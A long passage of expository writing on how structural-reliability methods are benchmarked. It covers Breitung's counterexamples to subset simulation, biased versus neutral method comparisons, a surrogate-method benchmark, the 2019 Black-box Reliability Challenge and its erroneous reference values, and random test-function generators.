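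Subset simulation uses only the order of g's values, so rescaling the whole of g would do no harm, but rescaling one component changes that order. An engineer who can see both components can put them on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation. That isn't possible when the simulation returns only the smaller of the two.

### What the earlier successes had tested

Breitung complained that many papers on subset simulation use similar, simple examples. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), an introduction to the method, demonstrates it on a linear function g. Over 100 runs, the method was fairly accurate and needed far fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo. But subset simulation assumes that lower values of g lead toward the failures, which is always true for a linear g because the regions below each threshold all lie in the same direction.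 The example shows how much computation the method saves when this assumption holds, but it could not have revealed a problem with the assumption.

Breitung accepts that subset simulation is efficient and does not suffer from high dimension. His objection is about the shape of g, so a benchmark suite can include problems with hundreds of inputs without testing his objection.

A function with several failure regions is not necessarily a hard test for subset simulation, even when runs miss some of the regions. One of Breitung's examples, g = 15 − |x₁x₂|, has four equally probable regions. Subset simulation found all four in only nine of 50 runs, and Breitung expected the missed regions to make the estimates too low. Kanjilal and Bect repeated the test with 12 in place of 15. Runs still missed regions, but the average estimates over 10,000 runs were slightly above the reference value. By symmetry,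 the same share of samples passes each threshold in all four regions, so a run that follows only one region still multiplies the right shares together. The four-branch function is probably an easy test for a similar reason, because the regions in its usual version have similar probabilities.

The earlier suites therefore did not represent any application in which g initially falls fastest towards a minor failure region. Whether this matters to a given engineer depends on how often such applications occur.

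### Showing that a failure exists and measuring how common it is

One counterexample is enough to prove that subset simulation can fail badly with two inputs. Breitung's counterexamples don't show how often this happens, because he chose his functions for the results they would give, just as an author with a new method might choose favourable ones. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) states that he devised the piecewise function to make the algorithm fail.

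The result depends heavily on the details of that function. If the x₁ term were a single straight line, from 0.85 at the origin to zero at x₁ = 4, the x₁ side would hold about 26% of the probability at the second threshold instead of 1%. About 13 of the 50 samples that a typical run keeps there would then be on the correct side, and the run would be unlikely to lose that side.

To measure how common the problem is, researchers would have to choose test problems without regard to how subset simulation performs on them, for example by drawing them at random from an engineering firm's past analyses. Even if the method succeeded on all 20 problems drawn this way, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 14%. That limit would not apply if an author had picked the problems by hand.

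Breitung does give reasons to think the problem occurs in practice. Many materials respond linearly to stress up to a limit and then behave differently, so a trend near the origin may not continue. He also quotes the reliability researcher Rüdiger Rackwitz, who wrote that multiple critical points are "not as infrequent as one might wish". This is an experienced engineer's judgement, though, and the four-region example shows that several critical points do not always spoil the estimate. The change of units is more worrying because it does not require an unusual system. Still, none of this shows how often the problem occurs, and Breitung noted that the large simulation studies needed to map the method's limits were lacking.

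### Replies and repairs

Breitung complained that his first counterexamples had not seemed to bother supporters of subset simulation. Later researchers took them seriously and mostly responded by changing the method. The OpenTURNS software documentation page *Subset sampling method* also warns users that counterexamples exist.

The simplest remedy is to use more samples, so that the main region is less likely to lose all of its samples at the second threshold. Breitung agrees that this works with enough samples. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell how many are enough, and nothing in the output shows that a region is missing.

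Kinnear and DiazDelaO instead use an algorithm that branches. After each stage, it looks for separate groups of samples, divides the input space between them and continues independently in each part, so samples on the x₁ side are then compared only with one another. For the same number of evaluations, it outperformed ordinary subset simulation on the piecewise function at every setting they tried. It also did so when they added 48 inputs that have no effect on g, though it performed less well than with two inputs. They acknowledged that counting only evaluations favours their method, because it leaves out the computation spent on grouping samples.

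Kanjilal and Bect divide the space in advance into wedges around the origin and give each wedge its own thresholds. With well-chosen wedges and 4,000 samples per stage, the typical error on the piecewise function fell from a factor of about 5 to about 1.5. But dividing the plane at x₁ = 0 gave no improvement, because the main failing region still shared a wedge with half of the minor one. On the four-region function, the wedges made the estimates of P_f somewhat less accurate, since each threshold was set from fewer samples. An engineer who uses wedges therefore loses some accuracy even on problems that don't need them, and whether the protection is worth that loss depends on the missing failure rate.

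Kinnear and DiazDelaO later argued that other methods that approach failure in stages, including cross-entropy sampling, share the weakness. They replaced the single large group of samples with a series of separate searches, each avoiding areas that earlier searches explored. The algorithm evaluates g halfway between two points and treats them as belonging to separate areas if the midpoint is safer than both.

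This approach also suits a harder example of Breitung's, the metaball function, in which a hill of safe inputs stands between the origin and the nearest failures. It is harder because almost no starting sample leads to the main failure region, whereas on the piecewise function an occasional run of subset simulation starts with samples that do.

Surrogate methods can also be misled, but some recover. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* tested a method that refines its approximation in one part of the input space at a time. In most runs on the piecewise function, the method at first underestimated the failure probability, then returned to a part it had neglected and corrected the estimate.

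Gerasimov and Vořechovský avoid the assumption by ignoring the size of g. On the metaball function, their estimate after 500 evaluations was 1.10 × 10⁻⁵, against a true value of 1.13 × 10⁻⁵. They also built a counterexample to their own method, which is more useful to a prospective user than another success would have been. In it, a small circular failure region lies in a highly probable area, and the search can surround the region with safe points and never enter it.

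Breitung's functions have become standard test problems. They fill a gap in the older suites, but developers now know them in advance and can tune their methods to them. A method that finds both regions of the piecewise function may therefore still miss a region hidden in some other way.

### Searching for the inputs that cause failure

Instead of only repairing subset simulation, Breitung argues, analysts should first find the input combinations that matter for failure, then describe the shape of those regions, and only then estimate a probability. Because the models are uncertain, he would rather report an approximate range than a precise figure. Engineers could also use a list of failing combinations, unlike a single probability, to decide what to strengthen.

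Breitung sketches a search over nested spheres centred on the origin. For each radius, the analyst looks for the lowest value of g on the sphere, starting from several points, and increases the radius until that value reaches zero. On the piecewise function, the lowest value at radius 3 is 0.2, on the x₂ axis. At radius 3.9 the lowest value is 0.10, on the x₁ axis, compared with 0.11 on the x₂ axis, and at radius 4 the search finds the main failing region. The lower value on the x₂ axis at radius 3 does not affect this result because the analyst searches each sphere afresh.

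Breitung concedes that this would take longer than subset simulation, and he gives no test results for it. Searching an entire sphere is difficult with many inputs, and it can also miss a region. The nearest failure may also be unimportant. In the 100-input function with 99 squares, the origin fails, so the search would immediately find a failure at a point with almost no probability around it. Breitung recognises that finding design points is not enough in high dimensions and suggests reducing the number of inputs first.

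Breitung also helped develop the design-point approximations that his proposal builds on, so he is not a neutral judge between the two approaches. His advice to use subset simulation only when a different kind of method can confirm the result doesn't depend on that preference. The second method has to rest on different assumptions, because another method that moves towards lower g in stages could miss the same region and appear to confirm the wrong answer.

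## Authors' own comparisons against neutral ones

Like Breitung, other reliability researchers have complained that their field relies on simple examples. None of them shows that authors pick examples because their own method performs best on them, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in reliability engineering. The available measurements come from bioinformatics, where researchers checked how new methods performed once other people tested them.

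### What reliability researchers say about their field

Eamon, Thompson and Liu (2005) write in *Evaluation of Accuracy and Efficiency of some Simulation and Sampling Methods* that papers on reliability methods typically test accuracy and efficiency on a few simple examples, with little comparison to other methods. They cite twelve works in support, one of which introduced two methods that estimate reliability from a small, fixed number of runs. Eamon and colleagues could find no evaluation of how well either method works, there or elsewhere.

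They responded by testing nine procedures on 198 functions. They varied the number of random inputs (2, 5 or 15), the inputs' distributions and spread, and the rarity of failure, and they made half of the functions nonlinear. However, all 198 functions come from one formula, which subtracts the sag of one or more loaded beams from the sag the designer allows. For realistic inputs, more load always brings a beam closer to failure and more stiffness always takes it further away, so the failures form a single region. The suite therefore cannot show whether a method would miss one of several failure regions, as subset simulation did on Breitung's piecewise function.

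More recent surveys describe a literature with many new methods and few broad comparisons. Song and Kawai (2023) cover 444 references in *Monte Carlo and variance reduction methods for structural reliability analysis*, and note that the occasional reviews and benchmark studies compare only a selected few approaches. Moustapha and colleagues found that most new surrogate methods change one or more parts of two older ones, AK-MCS and efficient global reliability analysis. Some authors instead design parts that only work together, but Moustapha and colleagues judge the benefit to be mostly marginal and say benchmarks do not systematically support it.

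Rashki and Faes, in *No-Free-Lunch theorems for reliability analysis*, want authors to state which problems a new method is designed for and which of those they tested. They also see value in showing where the method works badly. They base this on the optimization theorem that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible function. They argue that a method that does well on one class of problems must therefore do badly on the rest.

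The theorem gives every possible function the same weight, though, and most possible functions are patternless noise that no structure would produce. One method could still be better than another on nearly everything engineers build. But their advice to authors doesn't need the theorem, because a reader who knows where a method fails can decide whether to use it, even if the failures are uncommon.

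Aldosary, Wang and Li (2018) ran every method in their review, *Structural Reliability and Stochastic Finite Element Methods*, on the same set of problems and called the comparison unbiased. They also recommend a technique that Li helped develop for representing materials whose properties vary from place to place, and report that it was much more accurate and efficient than the alternatives in all their experiments. The technique is not one of the reliability methods in the comparison, and it may well be better than the alternatives. Still, readers need some way to judge neutrality other than an author's word.

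### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix and Eugster call a comparison study neutral if it meets three conditions:

- The comparison is the main focus of the article, so the article does not primarily aim to introduce a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral.
- The authors choose the evaluation criteria, methods and data sets in a rational way.

To explain the second condition, they contrast someone who published a new method six months ago with someone who has often used several of the competing methods as a consultant. The first person is likely to be less neutral, even without meaning to be. Researchers tend to accept a poor result from a competitor's method but look for a programming error when their own method gives one. They may also choose worse settings for methods they know less well.

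*Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (2017) therefore adds that a comparison's authors, as a group, should have about equal experience with every method, though this is very difficult to achieve. One study that compared two curve-fitting techniques, splines and fractional polynomials, managed it by including experts on both among its authors. Reliability researchers could do the same, for example by having developers of subset simulation and of surrogate methods agree on a set of problems and settings.

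Neutral authors can still choose an unrepresentative test suite. Eamon and colleagues appear to meet the first two conditions, since the comparison is their main subject and they credit the procedures to other researchers. However, they tested only beams. *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* (2008) summarizes six comparisons of methods for classifying patients from gene data. It counts them as neutral partly because their titles favour no particular method. It notes that most neutral comparisons in the field include common benchmark data sets, such as one on leukaemia. If those data sets are unusual, the studies could agree with one another and all be wrong about other diseases.

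### New methods in their own papers and in later ones

Boulesteix and Eugster also surveyed how authors report on their own methods. They picked out 59 articles on classification from 5,100 published in seven journals between 2010 and 2012. Of these, 55 compared at least two methods on real data, and 43 of the 55 introduced a new method. None of the 43 concluded that its new method was worse than existing ones. By contrast, five of the 12 articles that only compared existing methods named no clear winner.

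Roughly a third of the 43 articles concluded that their new method was generally superior, and another third that it was about as accurate but had some other advantage, such as speed. The rest concluded only that it performed similarly. Boulesteix and Eugster admit that sorting conclusions in this way is subjective.

The absence of negative results doesn't prove that any of the 43 articles misreported anything, because researchers rarely write up ideas that fail. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams independently trying the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a good result by luck, and one gets a good result by adjusting the method to its data. Readers see only the two successes, though at least one of those teams may have reported everything it did.

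A stronger test is to follow the same pair of methods from one paper to the next. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) did this for methods that process raw data from a microarray measuring DNA methylation, a chemical modification, at about 450,000 places in the genome. Suppose one team introduces method B and reports that it beats the older method A. Later, another team introduces method C and compares it with both. The second team wants C to win but has no obvious stake in whether B beats A, so Buchka and colleagues count its comparison of A and B as neutral. They also used studies that introduced no new method.

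They found 27 relevant studies and counted wins in two ways, with a tie counting as half a win. The first count treats each paper as one comparison. The second treats each test within a paper as a separate comparison, including tests that covered only some of the paper's methods.

| Unit of comparison | Pairs of methods | Newer method wins in its own paper | Newer method wins in neutral papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
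| Whole paper | 19 | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate test | 28 | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The newer method still won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so the field seems to have made progress. That progress can't explain the gap between the last two columns, however, because both contain the same pairs of methods. A win in a method's own paper is also nearly useless for telling good methods from bad ones, since almost every method has one.

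Buchka and colleagues calculated no confidence intervals because many of the comparisons share a paper or a method and so are not independent. If the 19 had been independent, each with a 64.3% chance of a win, 18 or more wins would have occurred about 0.3% of the time. The authors acknowledge other weaknesses. They did not search the literature systematically, and they recorded only which method won, not by how much. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were introducing a method and expected their results to be optimistic. Two papers could also run the same methods with different additional processing steps.

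Causes other than selective reporting can also produce the gap. Suppose each new method has a 64% chance of beating an older one in an honest test, and authors publish only if it wins. New methods would then win 100% of the comparisons in their own papers and 64% in later ones, even if every published paper reported all its results. Tuning a method to its test data would also widen the gap, as would authors' greater skill with their own methods. Buchka and colleagues suggest that authors test on the types of data they know, while later studies use types the authors did not anticipate. In that case, the original test suite was unrepresentative of later uses.

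Authors reported the equivalent of 27.5 losses for their own methods in 164 separate tests, so they were not hiding every unfavourable result.

Other researchers have tried to isolate the causes by experiment. Buchka and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Jelizarow and colleagues among the classification studies that illustrate how selective reporting and repeated searching through data make a new method look too good. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) examined what happens when researchers try many methods and present only the best result. They applied 124 classifier variants to real gene data and to altered versions of it, some of them randomly permuted. If a permutation removes any real link between genes and disease, no variant can do better than guessing, so any apparent success of the best one comes from selecting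 it out of 124.

A reliability researcher could run a similar check by entering identical copies of one method in a comparison, as Singh and colleagues did with a language model. The best copy's lead over the others would show how large a difference between different methods has to be to be meaningful.

### How far this carries over to reliability

Authors in reliability engineering have less freedom in how they report accuracy than those in bioinformatics, because nearly every test problem has a reference probability against which anyone can check an estimate. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* (2015) points out that in computational biology the truth is often unknown, which makes performance hard to measure. Buchka and colleagues sometimes had to judge from ambiguous graphs which method had performed best.

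But reliability authors have much more freedom in choosing problems. Suitable gene data are expensive to collect, while anyone can write down a new function of two inputs in a minute and test a method on it thousands of times. An author can therefore discard functions on which the method does badly with little effort. The incentives are the same in both fields, since a paper that introduces a method is easier to publish if the method wins.

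New reliability methods probably look better in their own papers than in later ones. We can't use the gap of 30 percentage points in Buchka's study to estimate how much better, because that gap depends on the habits of one small field and on how its papers measured success. To make the same measurement for reliability methods, a researcher could start with the many papers that introduce a surrogate method and compare it with AK-MCS, then look for later papers by other teams that tested both.

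### A benchmark built from interchangeable parts

The nearest thing to a large neutral comparison in reliability engineering is the benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues. They divided surrogate methods into four parts and chose a few options for each:

- The surrogate is a Gaussian process (also called Kriging), a sum of polynomials known as a polynomial chaos expansion, or PC-Kriging, which is a Gaussian process built around a polynomial trend.
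- The sampling method, which estimates P_f from the surrogate, is crude Monte Carlo, importance sampling or subset simulation.
- The learning function picks the next run of the real system. One option is the ratio U that AK-MCS uses, and another, the expected feasibility function, looks for inputs where g is probably close to zero. A third, for polynomials only, refits the surrogate to resampled runs and picks the input whose sign the refitted versions disagree about most.
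- The stopping rule ends the analysis when the bounds on β are close together, when β stops changing, or when both conditions hold.

The benchmark combined Kriging and PC-Kriging with all three sampling methods, two learning functions and three stopping rules, giving 36 strategies. Polynomials without Kriging were used with only one learning function and one stopping rule, which added three more strategies, one for each sampling method. All 39 were run on each of the 20 problems, 15 times in most cases. Including two methods without a surrogate, the total was over 12,000 analyses.

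This design makes it much easier to see why a strategy wins. In an ordinary paper, an author's new method may beat AK-MCS because of the advertised improvement or because the author also adopted a looser stopping rule. In the benchmark, each of the 18 strategies that use PC-Kriging has a counterpart that uses Kriging and is otherwise identical, so a developer can't make one part look better by changing another. All strategies also start from the same random seeds.

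The 20 problems have between 2 and 100 inputs and failure probabilities from 3.1 × 10⁻² to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Moustapha and colleagues ranked the strategies by the relative error in β, by the number of runs, and by a combination of the two. No strategy came first on every problem or by every measure. The strategies that led on error and on number of runs both used PC-Kriging with subset simulation, but they had different learning functions and stopping rules. In 69% of analyses, the strategy that led on number of runs needed at most twice the fewest runs any strategy needed.

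In the ranking by number of runs, an estimate counted as accurate enough if β was within 5% of the reference value. This tolerance is much more lenient for rare failures. A 5% error in β changes P_f by about 23% for the most common failure in the suite (β near 1.86), but by a factor of about four for the rarest (β near 5.15). An engineer who needs the probability itself might therefore prefer a different strategy from one who needs only β.

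The ranking of the parts also changed with the type of problem. With 20 or more inputs, Kriging, the expected feasibility function and importance sampling did noticeably worse, while polynomials improved relative to the rest. Nearly all the parts did worse when failures were very rare. Crude Monte Carlo declined most, because it could draw at most 10 million samples from the surrogate.

Without prior knowledge of the problem, Moustapha and colleagues recommend PC-Kriging, subset simulation, U, and either the bounds rule or the combined rule. They also give advice for particular kinds of problem:

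| Part | Fewer than 20 inputs | 20 to 100 inputs | β up to 3.5 | β of 3.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | PC-Kriging | Polynomials | Polynomials or PC-Kriging | PC-Kriging |
| Sampling method | Subset simulation | Subset simulation | Subset simulation | Subset simulation |
| Learning function | U | Resampling | Resampling or U | U |
| Stopping rule | Bounds or combined | Bounds or combined for accuracy, stability if cost matters | Bounds or combined | Bounds |

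The recommendations in this table conflict for a problem with 50 inputs and a very rare failure, since polynomials are recommended for many inputs and PC-Kriging for rare failures. The benchmark has too few problems of this kind to show which to use. Five of its 20 problems have at least 20 inputs and five have a reliability index β of at least 3.5, but only one is in both groups, a frame with 21 inputs and a β of about 3.51. The four problems with failure probabilities below one in a million have 2, 2, 6 and 10 inputs.

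Another weakness of the advice to use polynomials is that the benchmark tested them only with the resampling function and the stability rule, so their good results with many inputs could come from any of the three. The stability rule tends to stop early, which would make polynomials seem to need less computation. Separating these effects would require running polynomials with the other stopping rules.

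The support for PC-Kriging is better, although its share of the top places is less impressive than it looks. Moustapha and colleagues cite that share, roughly half, as evidence that PC-Kriging was the best surrogate. But 18 of the 39 strategies used it, so it would take 46% of those places by chance if these are raw counts. The comparison with Kriging is more convincing because just as many strategies used Kriging. PC-Kriging dominated the top of the accuracy ranking, where only a few Kriging strategies appeared.

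### What the crossed design leaves open

Running every combination on every problem doesn't help if the problems are unrepresentative. Moustapha and colleagues describe their 20 problems as representative of a wide range of real applications, but they limited the suite to the kinds of problem that papers on surrogate methods typically consider. Eleven came from the rprepo collection, and two were new models of a transmission tower. Of the other seven, five came from papers that introduced surrogate methods, so a surrogate had already worked well enough on them for its authors to publish the result.

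The 20 test problems came largely from the surrogate literature, which matters for the conclusion that surrogates have essentially no drawbacks. The researchers looked closely at the three hardest problems, including the 100-input function with 99 squares, where importance sampling fails. They found that the sampling methods often failed on these three even without a surrogate, and concluded that surrogates were never the main cause of failure. That may be true of these 20 problems, but a suite from this source is unlikely to include many systems that surrogates can't approximate.

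The choice of problems is less of a concern for ranking surrogates against each other. One problem came from the paper in which Schöbi, Sudret and Marelli applied PC-Kriging to rare events, but three came from the developers of AK-MCS, and those three probably favoured ordinary Kriging, if they favoured any surrogate.

The authors are not neutral in Boulesteix and Eugster's sense. Sudret and Marelli helped develop PC-Kriging for this purpose, invented the resampling function, and wrote the software that ran the benchmark, which PC-Kriging won. Their group knows better than anyone how to set up PC-Kriging, and it also chose the competing methods. Their framework lists neural networks and support vector machines as possible surrogates, but they tested neither, explaining that they preferred mature methods that were easy to run.

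However, they published the code and the problems, and they reported results that did not favour their own work. The resampling function did worse than U overall, and polynomials did poorly when judged on accuracy alone. To promote these methods, they could have shown only the problems with many inputs, where both did well. PC-Kriging's success therefore seems more likely to come from real merit or the group's experience with it than from selective reporting.

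An author can also remove some of the freedom to select by committing to the comparison's design before seeing the results, as Yeh did in the 2026 study of procedures for choosing the next run. Some methods may still be implemented better than others, and one competitor in Yeh's study only approximates a published method. The author also still chooses the problems. Moustapha and colleagues faced a harder test when they entered their recommended strategy in a 2019 challenge, where the organizers chose the problems and kept the formulas hidden.

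## The 2019 Black-box Reliability Challenge and its hidden problems

TNO, a Dutch research organization, created the challenge that Moustapha and colleagues entered. Its staff developed the idea with other researchers at a workshop in Delft in January 2018, and the Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Introduction* gives their reasons. Engineers had many reliability methods to choose from but no objective comparison of them. In existing comparisons, authors disclosed only their final results and could explore each test problem to an unrealistic degree. An author who has plotted g and knows its failure probability can choose settings that suit the problem, even if the published run uses only 200 evaluations.

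### How the challenge worked

The organizers kept the limit-state function g for each problem on their own server and ran the challenge from 28 March to 4 December 2019. Participants could download the distribution of every input, but to evaluate g they had to send sets of inputs to the server, which returned only the value of g for each set. When they finished a problem, they submitted a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f), which is 3.09 for a failure probability of 10⁻³.

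According to the Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Server interaction* page, the server recorded every request and tracked how much of the budget each participant had used. Participants therefore couldn't understate their number of runs. The server also accepted a submitted β without scoring it, and the organizers announced the reference values only on 20 December. This kept participants from submitting many answers to see which scored best, as they can in competitions that score entries on arrival.

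The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Challenge problems* page lists 27 problems, each with a budget of 10,000 evaluations. Sixteen had a single limit-state function g, and participants knew nothing else about it. The other eleven were multi-component systems. For these, the server returned a value for each component and for the whole system, but the organizers did not reveal how the system value depended on the components. Some functions returned no number for certain inputs, as happens when a structural simulation fails to converge, so methods had to handle missing values.

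Participants could practise on three tutorial problems with no limit on evaluations. One of these, RP33, was also among the 27 challenge problems. Its formula was secret, but its two components are linear functions of three inputs, so four runs are enough to work out both exactly.

### What kinds of problem the organizers chose

The organizers wanted to compare methods on both academic and real engineering problems, and to guide practice in fields from hydraulic to earthquake engineering. The full list, which they later published in rprepo, leans towards academic problems. Twenty-one of the 27 functions are formulas short enough to print, and 12 have only two inputs. Five come from one 2011 paper that introduced a new version of importance sampling. Two are Breitung's, including the piecewise function on which subset simulation usually loses the main failing region.

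The other six problems use numerical models, including a concrete beam and a soil engineering problem. In both, the organizers replaced the structural simulation with a surrogate, presumably to save computing time. This probably makes the problems easier for surrogate methods, because a smooth approximation should be easier to approximate than the original simulation.

Some of the failures are not rare. The system in RP55 fails 56% of the time, and P_f is above 0.002 in eleven of the 27 problems. On those eleven, crude Monte Carlo with the full 10,000 runs would typically come within about 0.06 of the true β. They can show which methods need fewer runs, but they are a weak test of accuracy on rare failures. At the other extreme, the failure probability in RP28 is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly contain no failures.

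Hiding the test functions did not make them any more representative, and it meant that outsiders couldn't object to the choice of problems until the contest was over.

### Who took part and what they found

Nine research groups submitted results, according to Moustapha and colleagues. The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Results* page compares the submitted values of β with the reference values in three plots, without naming the participants. It has no table of errors and no discussion of which kinds of problem produced the largest ones. Readers can see how widely the answers to a problem spread, but not which method produced a bad answer. The groups shared details of their algorithms at a second workshop in February 2020, and the organizers planned to write papers about the results.

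Moustapha and colleagues identified their own entry, which used the PC-Kriging strategy they recommend with the combined stopping rule. They report that it was both the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of the 27 problems. If nine equally good groups had competed, almost certainly none would have won 24 times by luck. Unlike in its own benchmark, the group did not choose the problems or the rules, so this result is much better evidence for the strategy than a win on problems it had chosen itself.

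It is harder to say which methods the strategy beat. If most of the other eight groups applied sampling methods directly to g, the result mainly confirms that surrogates reduce the number of runs needed. The problems may also have favored PC-Kriging, which uses a polynomial trend, because seven of the 16 functions in the first set are polynomials of degree four or less. RP107, for example, is linear in its ten inputs, and a real structure would rarely behave so simply.

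In a slide from *Surrogate models and active learning for reliability analysis*, Sudret, Moustapha and Marelli (2021) describe the competition's plots as containing "zero, one or more points per participant". So a group could apparently skip a problem or submit several answers to it, and a win might have come against fewer than eight rivals.

The later benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues reused eleven of the problems and gives better evidence about which ones are hard. When they ran their three sampling methods without surrogates, crude Monte Carlo failed on RP107 and RP111, whose failure probabilities are below one in a million. Importance sampling centred on a single design point failed on RP111, which has four separate failing regions, and on RP63, the 100-input function with 99 squares. They listed no failures of subset simulation. These results cover only three standard methods, and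 the groups in the challenge may have struggled with other problems.

### What hiding the functions prevented

With a public problem, a developer can adjust a method until its estimate matches the reference probability, or stop a run when the estimate happens to be close. Participants in the challenge could do neither, because they didn't know the reference probabilities. They also couldn't test a method on fifty functions and report only the best five, because the organizers chose the functions and published the results.

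A group could still leave out a problem on which its method gave erratic answers, and the anonymous plots made such gaps hard to notice. They also let groups with poor results stay anonymous while successful groups identified themselves. But some groups might not have entered at all if their names had been attached to their errors.

The server also allowed participants to switch methods partway through. An analyst could look at the first few hundred values of g and then decide what to try next. For a function of two inputs, 10,000 evaluations are enough for a grid of 100 by 100 points, which would reveal all but very small failing regions. This would hurt the group's efficiency score but not its accuracy score. The challenge therefore tested analysts together with their tools, which is realistic but makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to the algorithm.

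The organizers also weakened the challenge by hiding functions that were already in the literature instead of new ones. In RP28, the two inputs have means of 78,064 and 0.0104. Anyone who remembered those numbers from the 2011 paper could look up the formula, x₁x₂ − 146.14, and confirm it with a single run at the means, where g is 665.73. There is no evidence that anyone did so, but a developer may have tuned a method to the same functions years earlier without recognizing them in the challenge.

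Researchers also use "held-out" in a weaker sense. Jeon and colleagues tested a system in which a language model chooses the reliability method, using 20 problems they call held-out. None of the 20 was among the 150 examples on which they trained the model, so a good result can't come from memorizing them. However, they wrote the 20 problems themselves and used the same rule to decide the correct method in both sets. They could also have adjusted the rest of the system after seeing how it performed on the 20 problems. The TNO challenge gave stronger protection because its participants had no access to the formulas or the answers.

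### Wrong reference values

When only the organizers can see a problem, only they can check its answer. At least three of the 27 listed failure probabilities do not match the published formulas:

| Problem | Listed P_f | P_f from the formula | Listed β | β from the formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RP14 | 7.52 × 10⁻³ | 7.71 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.42 | 3.17 |
| RP25 | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.36 | 3.94 |
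| RP31 | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.58 | 2.73 |

The corrected value for RP14 comes from OpenTURNS's *Check reliability problems reference probabilities*, which reports a five-minute crude Monte Carlo run of 744 million evaluations. For RP25, OpenTURNS's *Benchmark the reliability solvers on the problems* lists 4.15 × 10⁻⁵, and numerical integration of the formula agrees to within 1%. Moustapha and colleagues use 3.20 × 10⁻³ for RP31, which also agrees with direct integration. The correction to RP25 reduces the number of problems in the collection with failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵ from six to five.

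If the organizers used the listed values in their plots, a group that solved RP14 perfectly would appear to have overestimated β by 31%, and a perfect answer to RP31 would appear 24% too low. The server may have run slightly different functions from the published ones, in which case the mistake is in the formulas. Either way, participants could not have found the mistake while the challenge was open.

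Other entries contain errors that are easier to spot. RP55 has a listed failure probability of 0.36, but its listed β of −0.15 corresponds to 0.56, and the formula also gives 0.56. In the printed formula for RP38, the cube of one input appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. With that formula, the system almost never fails, although the listed failure probability is 0.8%.

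A future challenge could still hide its problems, but its organizers could ask a second, non-competing team to recompute every reference value before the server opens.

### How researchers have used the problems since

Publishing the problems allowed other people to find these errors, but it also meant the problems could no longer serve as a hidden test. Rozsas and Slobbe (2019), in *Repository and Black-box reliability challenge 2019*, say that the challenge is closed but that visitors can still use the server, and they offer the functions as a repository for benchmarking. OpenTURNS, an open-source software library for analysing uncertainty, now has a suite of 26 problems that includes RP14, RP25 and others from the challenge. With a few lines of code, a user can print the true failure probability of every problem in the suite, which makes it as easy to tune a method to the answers as to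 find programming errors.

Moustapha and colleagues reused the 11 problems in the challenge's first set that have a printed formula. They left out that set's five numerical models, which were the part of the challenge closest to engineering practice. They also left out the second set, in keeping with their decision to study only single limit-state functions.

The organizers kept the 11 functions secret until after the challenge closed, so the group could not have tuned its entry to those formulas. The benchmark does not separately confirm the challenge result, because more than half of the benchmark's problems are ones the group had already attempted in the challenge, where its entry won nearly everything. Only the other nine problems could add independent evidence, and the group chose those itself.

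A new challenge would need new problems. The TNO team described the 2019 challenge as a first iteration, and after it ended they asked for volunteers to organize the next one and for people to donate problems. Donated problems would have to be unpublished, but a program that draws functions at random could supply as many problems as the organizers wanted.

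## Randomly generated test problems with known answers

A problem generator is a program that draws new test problems at random from a stated family. To be useful in a comparison, it must be able to produce problems that no developer has seen. Its designers must also describe the family, so that readers know what the results apply to. Every problem needs a correct answer, which the designers can either build in or compute with little effort. Most experience with such generators comes from optimization and program verification, so we discuss those fields first.

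### Building a function around its answer

An optimizer searches for the input at which a function is lowest. If a test function comes from a real application, that input may be unknown. *Software for Generation of Classes of Test Functions* (2011) describes GKLS, a generator by Gaviano, Kvasov and colleagues that avoids this difficulty by choosing the low points first and then building the function around them.

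GKLS starts with a smooth bowl, ‖x − T‖² + t, whose lowest point T is random. It then picks other random points and surrounds each with a ball, with no two balls overlapping. Inside each ball, it replaces the bowl with a polynomial that is lowest at the ball's centre and meets the bowl at the ball's surface. The user sets five numbers: how many inputs the function has, how many low points it has, the value at the lowest point of all, that point's distance from T, and the radius of the ball around it. GKLS draws everything else at random, produces 100 functions, and lists every low point of each.

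These settings largely determine how hard the problems are. By default, the radius of the ball around the lowest point is a sixth of the width of the search space. The ball fills at most about 9% of the space with two inputs, and at most about four parts in 100 million with ten. *Deterministic approaches for solving practical black-box global optimization problems* (2015), from the group that developed GKLS, warns that conclusions from test functions may hold only for the functions selected.

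Using GKLS also doesn't guarantee new test problems. *Computational and Exploratory Landscape Analysis of the GKLS Generator* (2023) points out that the same settings always produce the same class of 100 functions, and lists the eight classes that researchers use most. Developers can tune to these 800 functions as they can to any other fixed public suite.

Even truly new GKLS functions would share a weakness, because outside the balls every function is exactly a bowl whose only unknowns are its centre and height. With n inputs, n + 1 evaluations outside the balls are enough to work out the whole bowl, and any value that doesn't fit it must come from inside a ball. An optimizer that used this trick would do well on every GKLS class but probably not on other problems.

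### Moving and turning existing functions

The BBOB suite (short for black-box optimization benchmarking) has 24 basic functions and makes new versions of them, called instances, by random transformations. *COCO* (2019), which extends the suite to more inputs, gives the steps for a ridge-shaped function. The software first computes

z = QΛR(x − x_opt),

which means that it subtracts a random point x_opt from the input, rotates the result, stretches it along some axes and rotates it again. It then applies a fixed formula to z and adds a random constant, f_opt. The fixed formula has its lowest value, zero, at z = 0. The new function is therefore lowest at x_opt, where its value is f_opt, so nobody has to search for the answer.

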